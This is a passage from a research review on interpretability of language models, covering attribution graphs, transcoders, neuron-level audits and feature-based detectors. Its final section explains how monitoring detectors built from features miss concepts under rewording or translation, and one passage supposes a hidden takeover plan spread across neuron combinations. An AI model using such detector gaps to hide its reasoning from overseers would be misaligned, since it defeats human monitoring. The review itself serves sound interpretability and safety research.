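They began with "Copyright (C", a prompt they had already studied with a different method. Their earlier work had found chains of features that persist from layer to layer, including some for words beginning with C. The new method ranked one of these chains highest, so it recovered at least part of a known structure.

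For each of five prompts, the team then looked at the most important feature for the next token. They interpreted each feature by the tokens it promoted most on that prompt.

| Prompt | Model's most likely next token | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")" (82%) | closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan" (81%) | various surnames of people called Michael |
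| Make America Great | "Again" (95%) | capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question" (6%) | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello" (9%) | code |

The team counted a match between the top feature and the model's prediction on two of the five prompts, the first and the fourth. They argued that if the last step before the output explains nothing, the earlier steps can't explain the output either.

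Looking only at the top feature is a strict test, because several features can produce a token together. One feature for surnames after "Michael" and another for basketball could jointly favour "Jordan" even if neither stands for him. The inputs to the top features were a more serious problem. For the closing parenthesis, the team looked at the strongest input to the top feature from each of three earlier places in the model. Two of these inputs had no clear meaning, and the third seemed to respond to casual exclamations. At least two of the three were also among the strongest inputs to the "question" feature. Features that contribute to both a copyright notice and a line from *Hamlet* probably do something generic, so they don't explain why the model chose either answer.

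Ablating chains of features with a clear meaning had sensible effects on the output, and the team could often find an informative feature somewhere in a graph. But they couldn't use the graphs to learn why the model wrote what it did at each step, which was their goal.

Five prompts are too few to estimate a success rate. If they were a random sample, two successes in five would give an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85%. Counting the "Michael" feature as a third success would change the interval to about 15% to 95%.

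The prompts weren't a random sample. They don't follow a template, but they include a political slogan, a line of Shakespeare and a song lyric, all of which GPT-2 may have partly memorised. For two of the prompts, GPT-2's most likely next token had a probability below 10%, so there was no strong prediction to explain.

### Whether cross-layer features make the difference

Udell's team concluded that ordinary SAEs, each of which describes one place in the model, can't be combined into full explanations. They pointed to Anthropic's account of two-digit addition in Claude as evidence that features spanning several layers can be combined this way.

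That comparison changes too many things at once. Anthropic studied a much more capable model on different prompts, used transcoders instead of SAEs, held the attention patterns fixed, and grouped features by hand. Any of these differences could have made the graphs clearer.

Inaccurate gradient estimates may also explain some of the uninformative links. Udell's team used plain gradients to estimate which features mattered, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found plain gradients close to useless for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. If they are similarly inaccurate in GPT-2 small, better dictionaries wouldn't fix the links that result from these bad estimates.

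In the overview of circuit tracing by Lindsey and colleagues, cross-layer transcoders did only moderately better than per-layer ones on GPT-2, as measured by how much of the influence on the output each graph traced back to the input words rather than to error nodes. This doesn't measure whether a person can understand the graph. In the MIT licence example from Gemma 2 2B, the per-layer graph was more informative.

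Goodfire tried cross-layer features on GPT-2 small, the same model Udell used. Its researchers chose a prompt about a war that began in 1711 because an earlier study had already worked out much of the mechanism. The task also relies heavily on MLP blocks, which transcoders are designed to describe. The prompt should therefore have been a favourable case for showing that cross-layer features are enough to make the model's circuits clear.

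The transcoder found relevant features without the careful experiments used in the earlier study. But the most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted numbers above about 12, especially those above 60, largely regardless of the starting year. It would promote "62" even for a war that began in 1790. It looks like part of a greater-than mechanism on the original prompt partly because that prompt contains "11".

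Other influential features had even less to do with comparing years. One ranked 14th of 137 even though it promoted small numbers, which works against the task. Another promoted even numbers after odd starting years and ranked sixth of 146 for the answer "20". In other text, this second feature was active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggested that it represents opposition more generally.

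Goodfire called the overall picture somewhat less clean than the earlier account, in which individual neurons made years after the starting year more likely and years before it less likely. Goodfire suggested that combining scores over many prompts might remove the distracting features. The result makes it less likely that cross-layer features alone explain the difference between Udell's graphs and Anthropic's, though one prompt isn't enough to be sure.

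### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report the best-known successes in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku is a commercial model, so these circuits clearly come from a model with ordinary training.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The attribution graph supported the two-step account. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, features for "capital" activated features for saying a capital, and the two paths combined to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

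The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features in the original model to negative multiples of their usual values. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand.

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital but hardly affected Texas.
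- Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same question about Oakland, found the features for California, and put them in place of the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce. Swapping in places that weren't US states sometimes took a stronger intervention, which the researchers thought might mean that their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

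These interventions are stronger evidence for some links than for others. The way the researchers intervene guarantees that some effects on features in early layers will match the graph, whether or not the model works that way. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

The mechanism also seems to extend to other models. In the later overview, Lindsey and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B, given a reworded version of the question, activated Texas features and then features for saying "Austin". Its graph had shortcuts from Dallas to Austin too.

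### Two-digit addition, and a citation that needs it

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Haiku contained two main kinds of path, which together favoured 95. One used approximate sizes and led to a feature for sums near 92. The other used the last digits, where a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" led to features for sums ending in 5.

Anthropic's researchers tested the paths by reversing the features for a last digit of 6. This weakened the last-digit path and left the approximate path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as the graph would suggest. The exact digit is harder to explain. Adding the remaining digit to itself fits only one of two results. It gives the 8, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8, but reversing the features for 9 produced 91, and 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The researchers warned against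 reading much into the particular numbers.

The features used for isolated sums also activated in more ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 activated on astronomical tables, a spreadsheet of costs and academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the next token was the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. The graph for this prediction included five recognisable features from the simple addition problems, along with features for when the journal began.

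Suppressing the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 changed the model's prediction. Replacing it with the feature for adding two 9s changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the correct digit for 9 + 9. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that a circuit found on an artificial prompt also works on ordinary text in an ordinarily trained model.

The citation example doesn't show how much ordinary text researchers can explain. Lindsey and colleagues found it by searching for places where a feature they already understood was active. Such a search can show the range of contexts in which one feature is active, but it leaves out all the text where no familiar feature appears. They also couldn't say how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

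Even simple addition may work differently from how the attribution graphs show it. According to the overview by Lindsey and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. The graphs contain separate lookup features for different combinations of digits and don't recover the helix. Transcoders may have split one continuous structure into many features, in which case the graphs could predict the results of some interventions but miss the model's general method for addition.

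### How often the graphs explain anything

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this was difficult to quantify precisely. They also wrote that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, but gave no number.

The estimate of a quarter is unusually candid, and it's more useful than a list of successes with no indication of how often the method failed. But it applies to the prompts the researchers chose, not to ordinary text. They didn't report how many prompts they had tried or define what counted as satisfying. If they had tried exactly 100, the 95% interval would be about 17% to 35%, but only for the kind of prompts they tend to try. People looking for an interesting mechanism presumably choose prompts that seem likely to have one, so the rate on random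 text could be lower. It could also be higher if most ordinary predictions are simple.

The published examples went through a second round of selection. Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools. For example, the case studies probably leave out behaviours that depend on where the model attends. The published mechanisms may therefore differ systematically from the rest.

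A failure to find a feature can also be hard to interpret. The researchers studied Haiku writing rhyming couplets, and in about half of the poems they investigated, they found features for the final word active before the model had begun the second line. For example, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active right after a first line ending in "grab it". In the other half, the model may not have planned its rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word it planned, and a graph would look the same in either case.

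One follow-up test in the case studies used a random sample of 25 poems. The researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of each poem's first line, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. Because this figure includes the failures, it provides some evidence about other poems of the same kind. None of the case studies reports a similar figure for how often the graph itself was right.

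A successful graph may also leave out much of what the model computes on its prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths on almost every prompt, and said their most consistent finding was how complex the model's responses are. They also left out what they call boring parts of the graph, such as the many features that merely indicate that a prompt is about numbers. The model's computation depends on these parts, and on ordinary text they may make up most of it.

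### Different circuits within one task

Even a good explanation of one prompt may not carry over to a similar one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. Its method, ACC++, finds the earlier components that made an attention head attend to a particular word, and the direction in the residual stream that carried the signal. ACC++ uses the original model and doesn't require training a dictionary.

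They varied the wording of the prompts, using 15 templates, and the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, while in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", it is the first. They then measured how much the circuits for different prompts overlapped and grouped similar ones.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia 160M, they split into a larger number of small groups according to the wording. Tests on GPT-2 small alone would therefore not have shown how much rewording a prompt matters in Pythia.

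The two groups in GPT-2 share many parts. One of Wang and colleagues' name mover heads copies the answer in both, but the signals that determine where it attends differ sharply. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. This mark doesn't help when the answer is the first name, so the circuit relies on more general signs of parallel or repeated structure. A circuit diagram that lists only heads would not show this difference.

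Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern in mGPT, a multilingual model, when they translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model reused components across languages, but some signals were specific to each language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and genetic distance was 0.88, although it was based on only six pairs of languages.

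This evidence also has gaps. For the grouping, Franco and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the results don't cover its mistakes. ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and these passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The description of the "second item" signal is therefore less certain than the finding that the signals differ.

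Haiku's circuits vary in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The model represented much the same information each time, but the features that most influenced its answer changed. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that few features recur across examples of a task.

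### Models made to have small circuits

Researchers can also change the model so that its circuits are easier to find. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six published circuits to check how well each preserved the model's behaviour, how localised the behaviour was, and whether the circuit contained unnecessary parts. The circuits that researchers had written into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

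In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could perform each of several simple tasks.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To solve it, the model used two neurons in an early MLP block, one to detect quotation marks and one to distinguish single from double ones. A later attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's output to the end of the string. Among models with similar loss on the training text, circuits in the sparse models were on average about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models.

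Gao and colleagues estimated that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The tasks were also handmade, so the prompts were artificial as well as the training.

To connect the results to ordinary models, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and an existing dense model at each layer. They could then change an interpretable unit in the sparse model, translate the change, and check whether the dense model's output changed as expected. In preliminary tests on simple tasks it did, which suggests that the dense model has usable information in the matching directions. This doesn't establish that the dense model computes its answer with the same small circuit, just as a transcoder may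 produce the right outputs by a different route from the model it imitates.

Ordinary models may also contain small circuits. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the part of a model, at a given size, that best approximates its full output. In several language models, a small part, mostly early-layer nodes, could reproduce the most likely next tokens. This makes compact explanations of some predictions seem more plausible, but even a small set of nodes can be impossible for a person to interpret.

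### A sample that could settle the question

To find out how typical the successes are, researchers would have to choose the prompts before knowing which ones work. They could draw passages at random from a stated source, such as web pages or chat logs, and pick a random token in each. Many tokens are easy to predict, like the "of" in "a lot of", so they should also report results separately for easy and difficult tokens. Otherwise a method could get a high average by explaining only the easy predictions.

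Researchers should also fix the model, dictionary, pruning thresholds and time allowed per prompt in advance. Lindsey and colleagues say that when their method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, so two hours would be a reasonable limit. Without a limit, analysts could keep regrouping features until they found some explanation.

"Satisfying insight" would need a definition that someone else could check. For each graph, the analyst could record predictions of the model's output after several interventions, including some on reworded versions of the passage. A second person would then run those interventions, along with equally large changes to randomly chosen features. The graph would count as a success only if the analyst's predictions were right clearly more often than those of someone who had seen the passage but not the graph. Every failure would count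 in the total and be listed with its apparent cause, such as error nodes, missing attention circuits or features that nobody could label.

If the true success rate were 25%, a sample of 100 prompts would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and 400 prompts would reduce it to about 4. Analyzing 400 prompts at two hours each would take 800 hours. That is a lot of work for one team but not for a field that has already generated thousands of graphs. Lindsey and colleagues counted more than 7,000 on one public website by the time of their overview.

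Templates would make the sample much less informative than it looks. If there are m prompts per template and the results within a template have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 400 prompts from 20 templates and a correlation of 0.5, this is 400 / 10.5, or about 38, and the margin of error rises to about 14 points. The results from Pythia and GPT-2 suggest that the correlation could be high, and that it could depend on the model.

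The same sample could test Udell's explanation for his team's failure. Researchers would trace every prompt with ordinary SAEs, per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders in one model, keeping the gradient method and the rules for success the same. They would then compare the dictionaries on the prompts where one succeeds and another fails. Suppose cross-layer transcoders alone succeeded on 40 prompts and per-layer ones alone on 20. If the two were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

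## Using neurons as the units instead of learned features

The alternative to these dictionaries that needs the least compute is to use the neurons inside an MLP block as the units. Neurons are already separate numbers, they need no extra training, and a circuit made of them has no reconstruction error. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things and neuron circuits seemed to need far too many neurons. Work published in 2026 challenges both reasons.

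### Neuron circuits for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues built circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for the verb-agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues used. The tasks cover four kinds of sentence, which begin like "The parents", "The athlete that the managers", "The athlete that the managers like" and "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they scored the model's units on 300 singular–plural pairs and kept the highest-scoring ones. They measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs, using mean ablation.

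Without a learned dictionary, one can describe an MLP block by its neurons or by its output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used the output. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output.

For example, if a neuron for plural subjects has the value 2 and writes in the direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the block's output is (1, −1, 1, 1). A circuit made of neurons needs one unit to keep this signal, but a circuit made of output entries needs all four, and in Llama the output has 4,096 entries. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear function also makes neurons more likely to specialize, because it treats each one separately. The scores are consistent with this, since a few neurons had very high scores and accounted for much of the total effect.

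When neurons were scored with integrated gradients, their circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Scoring them with RelP eliminated the difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated gradients probably did worse because they can be noisy in deep models, and with a noisy ranking, a circuit has to include many unimportant neurons before it contains all the important ones. RelP's approximations affect only the ranking, since the final tests ran on the original model.

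Arora and colleagues repeated the scoring with zero as the comparison value to test whether the result depends on matched pairs. Neuron circuits were again considerably smaller than the alternatives, whether the ablation used averages or zeros. In tests with paired sentences on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neuron circuits were again much smaller than output circuits and close in size to SAE circuits.

These results remove one argument for SAEs, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Even the test without pairs used sentences from the same templates. The ablation also left the attention heads intact, so the 200 neurons account for what the MLP blocks contribute but not for how the model finds the subject. Those neurons also cover only one kind of sentence, and Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur even across examples of a single task.

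A small circuit can also be hard to understand. One of the highest-scoring neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" had an automatic label about the token "podem", Portuguese for "they can". When Arora and colleagues looked at the texts themselves, they found that the neuron takes strongly negative values on plural English subjects, such as "they". Its positive values were less consistent but seemed to mark plural verb forms in Spanish and Portuguese. The neuron's role in the circuit makes sense given these patterns, but it could not have been inferred from the label.

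### The capital of Texas without a dictionary

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. In Llama, they found 257 high-scoring neurons and hand-picked 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the ones in Haiku, even though the model and the units were different.

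Multiplying the values of a group's neurons by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

The test of a single neuron is more convincing because it covers 50 questions. The researchers took the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group and varied its strength from zero to twice its normal value. On most questions, changing the neuron's strength could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

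The experiment shows that neurons can support the same kind of account as transcoder features, but not that the account is complete, because it leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Some of the 23 it includes fit their groups loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

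### Where learned features still help

Transcoders relearn many of the neurons they replace. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for features whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In late layers, these features typically accounted for about half of all feature activations. They were also the only features that recurred reliably when the researchers retrained a transcoder with a different random seed.

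A replacement model built from neurons used only the most active ones (around 50 per token), with one trained linear correction applied to the result. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a replacement model built from transcoders, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves reconstruction but has little effect on the model's predictions.

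Learned features did better than neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then looked at the text on which each was most active. That text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for features and almost none for neurons. Neurons also matched few features in early layers. There is therefore still a reason to train a dictionary when studying specific phrases or early processing.

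Any estimate of how many neurons have a single meaning also depends on the range of activation strengths examined. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but the neurons did noticeably worse when the researchers included weaker activations.

### Cammarata's case for clean neurons

The most widely discussed estimate comes from Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published on 15 October 2026. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons well known. He now thinks, as a working hypothesis, that he and others misread the evidence and that researchers can study most neurons directly.

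He counts neuron poles instead of whole neurons. In most recent language models, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers that the MLP block computes from its input:

a = SiLU(g) × u

Here g controls a gate. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative. The other number, u, can have either sign. If g = 3, then a is about 5.7 for u = 2 and about −5.7 for u = −2. If g = −4, the gate is nearly closed and a is only about −0.14 for u = 2.

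A neuron adds its activation *a* times a fixed direction *w* to the residual stream, so a strong positive activation pushes the stream along *w* and a strong negative one pushes it the opposite way. These two signs are the neuron's poles. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the input directions that drive the two poles are nearly perpendicular, so the poles can respond to quite different texts. If a neuron has one role for each sign, counting its poles as separate units gives each unit a single role.

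Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches from one pattern into related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might mistake this for superposition.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the 2020 paper presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. The pool table and the train are stronger evidence than the cats and cars, because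 a V shape explains them and a mixture of cats and cars would not predict them. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata reports something similar in a language model. The neuron he found, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post about the essay and the reactions to it, was active on "pr", on base64 strings and on some Bengali text. The base64 strings decoded to words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

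### Why 1.7% and 90% aren't comparable

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. He contrasts this with a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, which found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

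The two figures measure different things. The 2023 project used GPT-4 to write a description of each neuron, then tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. A neuron could fail because it responded to a mixture of things, because GPT-4 described it badly, or because a correct description was too vague to predict exact values. The new audit estimates how many functions a pole has, and a pole with only one could still fail the 2023 test.

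Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a second audit, which keeps the model fixed. Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons to have one main meaning. The sample is large enough that the margin of error from chance is only about 4 percentage points. But the tools and the standard both changed after 2023, so no one can tell how much each contributed to the rise from 1.7% to 70%. The further rise to 90% involves a different model and a count of poles instead of neurons.

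Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that his percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as "one thing". His Titanic neuron, for example, activates strongly on the ship but also weakly on subjects such as other voyages and steam engines. He says the percentages should be only a broad indication of how legible a network is.

### The technical paper

The essay's promised technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of the neurons in its MLP blocks. Cammarata audited a different model, so the paper doesn't directly check the 90% figure. It also isn't an independent check of his hypothesis, because he is one of its five authors, all from Goodfire.

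To test whether weak activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of these neuron activations to zero on every run, which increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. This gives some support to Cammarata's focus on strong activations, but an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on rare text. In a related objection to Goodfire's work, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how interpretable a model looks depends on the prompts one studies.

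Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouping similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Counting modes is a better test than checking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, because it measures what the neuron does in the model. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

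AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's value on each token from the description. When these predictions replaced the strong activations of an ablated neuron, they undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.
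- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests address Cammarata's claim much more directly than a count of meanings does. But the 95% is easier to reach than it sounds, because random text is usually about something else. It is also a poor guide to how often an alarm based on the description would be right. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge makes a mistake on 5% of both active and inactive passages. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so the neuron would be active in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

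*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which comes from outside Goodfire, supports part of the argument. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons write as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can look polysemantic from its inputs and still have one effect. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). Its automatic description, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John.

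### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The history of the "do it yourself" neuron may explain how it came to respond to both "iy" and "do it yourself", and that would be a real discovery about training. But someone monitoring the model sees only that the neuron is active, and can't tell whether the text contains a name with "iy" in it or advice on home repairs. For monitoring, the neuron has two meanings, however closely related their origins. The essay gives no figure for how many of the 90% would move to another category under this stricter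 standard.

A loose standard is also hard to fail, because an inventive person (or a language model) can usually find something in common among any dozen texts. The V shape holds up fairly well against this criticism because it also predicts what should not activate the neuron. The evidence for a common theme is weaker when it consists only of the examples that suggested the theme.

Nanda also objects that explaining part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times article, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both labels could be correct without revealing the plan. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs and far more combinations of three or more. Even with every neuron labeled, researchers would still need circuits to learn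 how the neurons work together.

If 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning, about 92,000 don't. Understanding most of a model is enough for many scientific purposes, but not for ruling out a hidden behaviour, which may use neurons that are hard to label.

Cammarata responds to the problem of scale by arguing that understanding accumulates, because each explained neuron narrows down the possible explanations for its neighbours. That may be right, but he says it is highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). This doesn't contradict the 90% figure, since researchers can name what a neuron responds to without knowing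 what the model does with it.

### A blind test of neuron labels

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a simple blind test of neuron descriptions, much like the one Heap and colleagues used for SAE labels. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used only each description to sort 20 new texts into ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. Neurons in a model designed for sparse activity scored 0.866, where guessing gives 0.5. This was 43% better than an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies that the ordinary model scored about 0.61. That is a poor score, but GPT-4o-mini is a weak labeller by 2026 standards.

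A test of Cammarata's claim should use better labellers and harder texts. Researchers would draw neurons at random from every layer and treat each pole separately. The labeller would see half of the texts and write down what should and shouldn't activate the pole. A separate judge would then sort the other half, which would include weak activations and near misses. For the V-shape neuron, the near misses would include cats seen from behind and cars seen from the side. Researchers would report separate scores for strong and weak activations.

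The judges shouldn't know whether a unit is a neuron, a transcoder feature or a random direction in the same layer, because they might try harder to find a theme in the units they expect to be meaningful. They should also predict which words become less likely when someone ablates the unit, to check its effect on the model's output. A description would fail this test if it missed one of those words, such as "John".

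To find out whether the standard for one meaning is too loose, the researchers could add fake neurons, each made by mixing the texts of two unrelated ones. Suppose labellers find one main meaning in 90% of the real neurons and in 60% of the fakes. If they never overlook a real single meaning and treat real mixtures like fake ones, the true share p satisfies

0.90 = p + 0.60 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 0.75. If they were fooled by only 10% of the fakes, p would be about 0.89, and the original 90% would be nearly right.

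## Reading a model's internal state with features

Someone monitoring a model starts from a concept, such as a request for help with a crime, and needs to know whether the model is representing it on an unlabelled text. A blind test of labels works in the other direction, checking whether a description fits a given unit.

### Turning a feature into a detector

The work begins with a search for candidates. The researcher collects texts that contain the concept and similar texts that don't, runs the model on both sets, and ranks the features by

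| average activation with the concept − average activation without it |

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose their features by comparing two sets of text. The sets must differ only in the property being studied, because features respond to any systematic difference. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared harmful requests with harmless ones, only the harmless set contained questions, so one of the best features for telling the sets apart was active on question marks.

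Next, someone labels the candidates. The easiest way is to look only at the texts on which a feature is most active. Smith and colleagues also gave their labelling model texts from lower levels of activation and random texts on which the feature was silent. They then gave the model new texts without activation values, and it estimated how active the feature was on each. The label's score was the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values, so a label scored well only if it separated strong activations from weak ones.

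They also recommend giving more weight to features that are often active. A dictionary could devote most of its features to particular pairs of words, which are easy to label, and represent everything else with a few unintelligible features. Its average score would be high, but most of the features active on a typical text would make no sense to a reader.

The label then needs two more tests. Texts that activate the feature weakly show whether it is also active on text the label doesn't describe. To find cases where the concept is present but the feature is inactive, the researcher has to collect examples of the concept without using the feature, including examples with unusual wordings and in other languages.

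After that comes the threshold above which an activation counts as a detection. Suppose a researcher tests a feature on 1,000 texts with the concept and 1,000 without it:

| Threshold | Detections with the concept | False alarms without it |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 900 | 200 |
| above 2 | 700 | 20 |
| above 5 | 300 | 1 |

The label fits almost every text in the last row, which covers only the strongest examples. Someone who looks only at those examples won't see the 700 texts that the feature misses at that threshold, or the 200 false alarms that come with a threshold low enough to catch most of them.

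The final step is to validate the chosen feature and threshold, without changing them further, on new text from the setting where the detector will run. Scores on the text used to choose the threshold will usually be too high.

### Labels that fit and detectors that fail

One feature for Gemma 2 9B had a label about mentions of living rooms. Kantamneni and colleagues used it to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and it got an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64.

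The feature was less active on the phrase in all 15 other languages tested than in English, and it wasn't active on the French at all. The label fitted the strongest examples because those were in English. It was too broad as a label for a detector, which anyone could have avoided by switching languages.

A wrong label can also make a good detector hard to find. Another feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label described the names of researchers and scientific authors, so someone who searched the labels for "Italy" would not have found it.

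Other features score well for reasons unrelated to the concept. One distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

Some misses come from the dictionary itself, as when absorption leaves a feature for words beginning with S silent on "short".

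### Features that disappear when the wording changes

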